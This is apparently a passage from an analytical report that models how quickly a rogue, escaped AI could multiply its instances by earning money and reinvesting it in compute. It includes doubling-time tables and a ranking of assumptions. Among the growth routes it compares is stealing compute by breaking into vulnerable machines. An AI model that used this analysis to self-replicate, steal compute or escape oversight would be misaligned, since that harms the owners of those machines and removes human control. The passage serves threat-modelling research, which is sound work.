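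Several small setbacks can together slow growth a great deal. Suppose the AI in the middle case earns 10% less than expected, loses 5% of its revenue, pays 10% of the rest to whoever launched it, and waits 40 days for its money instead of 30. Each change alone would leave the doubling time between 59 and 69 days, but all four together would raise it to 193 days.

### Growth that slows down

An AI's growth factor per cycle, m, will probably fall as the AI grows. If each cycle takes 30 days, a fall in m from 2 to 1.1 lengthens the doubling time from 30 days to 218 days.

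Suppose that m falls by the same amount with each doubling, from 2 to 1.1, as the AI grows from 10 instances to a million. This growth would take almost three years. The first four doublings would take about 131 days in total, an average of 33 days each, and the last four would take 483 days. Extrapolating from the first four would give a forecast of about 18 months. If m fell to 1 along the way, the AI would never reach a million instances.

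m would not necessarily fall steadily. In Ånestrand's branch of *AI 2027*, a stronger model leaks and quickly replaces most of the rogue population, which would push m up again. A population could therefore stall for months, then resume its earlier pace when it obtained better weights.

The world's supply of hardware limits how far the AI can grow, but that supply is growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or about 213 days. In the middle case, the AI's share of that capacity would double every 67 days, which can't go on for long. In the slow case, the AI would keep adding instances, but its share would halve about every 19 months. With a 30-day cycle, the AI needs an m of about 1.10 to keep its share constant.

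### From doubling time to elapsed time

Growing from 10 instances to a million takes 16.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000). The table shows how long this would take in each of the three growing cases if its growth rate stayed constant.

| Doubling time | 10 to 1,000 instances | 10 to 100,000 | 10 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 80 days | 160 days | 200 days |
| 51 days | 11 months | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
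| 340 days | 6 years | 12 years | 15 years |

The column for 1,000 instances is the most believable, because that many instances would hardly affect prices. A million instances would need about 444,000 GPUs, roughly nine times the earlier guess for the size of the whole short-notice rental market.

Starting size matters most when growth is slow. An AI that began with 100 instances instead of 10 would skip 3.3 doublings, saving 40 days in the fast case and more than three years in the slow one. A theft or a generous backer could therefore matter more to an AI with a thin profit margin than anything it earned in its first few years.

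### The assumptions ranked

The ranking below is a judgement about which assumptions most affect whether doubling takes weeks or years, or whether there is no growth. Unless the table gives other values, each row changes one assumption in the middle case, where the doubling time is 51 days.

| Rank | Assumption | Range | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue ratio m | 0.67 to 3 | From halving every 52 days to doubling every 19 | Mostly guessed; a few tests and one simulated theft |
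| 2 | Source of compute | Stolen, rented or bought | 3 hours, 51 days or 416 days | Break-in speed measured on prepared targets; number of vulnerable machines guessed |
| 3 | Reinvestment cycle L | 2 to 210 days | 3.4 to 359 days | Payment terms published; time to find customers guessed |
| 4 | Fall in m with size | From 2 to 1.1 | From 30 days to 218 | Guessed |
| 5 | Savings and other spending | 20% of profit diverted, or a 90-day reserve | 62 or 177 days | Guessed |
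| 6 | Ordinary losses | 5% to 20% of revenue | 59 to 114 days | Guessed |

The source of compute has the widest range, but m ranks first because it determines whether an AI that pays for its compute grows at all. The three-hour figure for stolen compute also holds only until the vulnerable machines run out, perhaps within days. The last two rows would rank higher for an AI with an m of 1.1, since a 10% loss or a 10% payment to a backer would end its growth.

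L is easier to estimate than m because marketplaces publish their review and holding periods. The top of L's range includes a 180-day wait for servers, like the one buyers faced in April 2026, but a buyer might not wait at all when servers are oversupplied.

Nobody has measured m or L for a rogue AI, since full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October. Qu and colleagues noted in April that the field lacked comprehensive benchmarks measuring both revenue and costs even for ordinary agents. The smart-contract search measured both, but only for one kind of theft and with simulated money. Most other values of m in the ranking's range combine income from one source with costs from another.

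Running costs are the best-measured part of m, but even they vary widely. In mid-2026 an H200 rented for between $2.38 and $6.31 an hour, depending on the provider and terms. If GPU rent were its only cost, an AI with an m of 1.5 at the lower price would have an m of 0.57 at the higher one.
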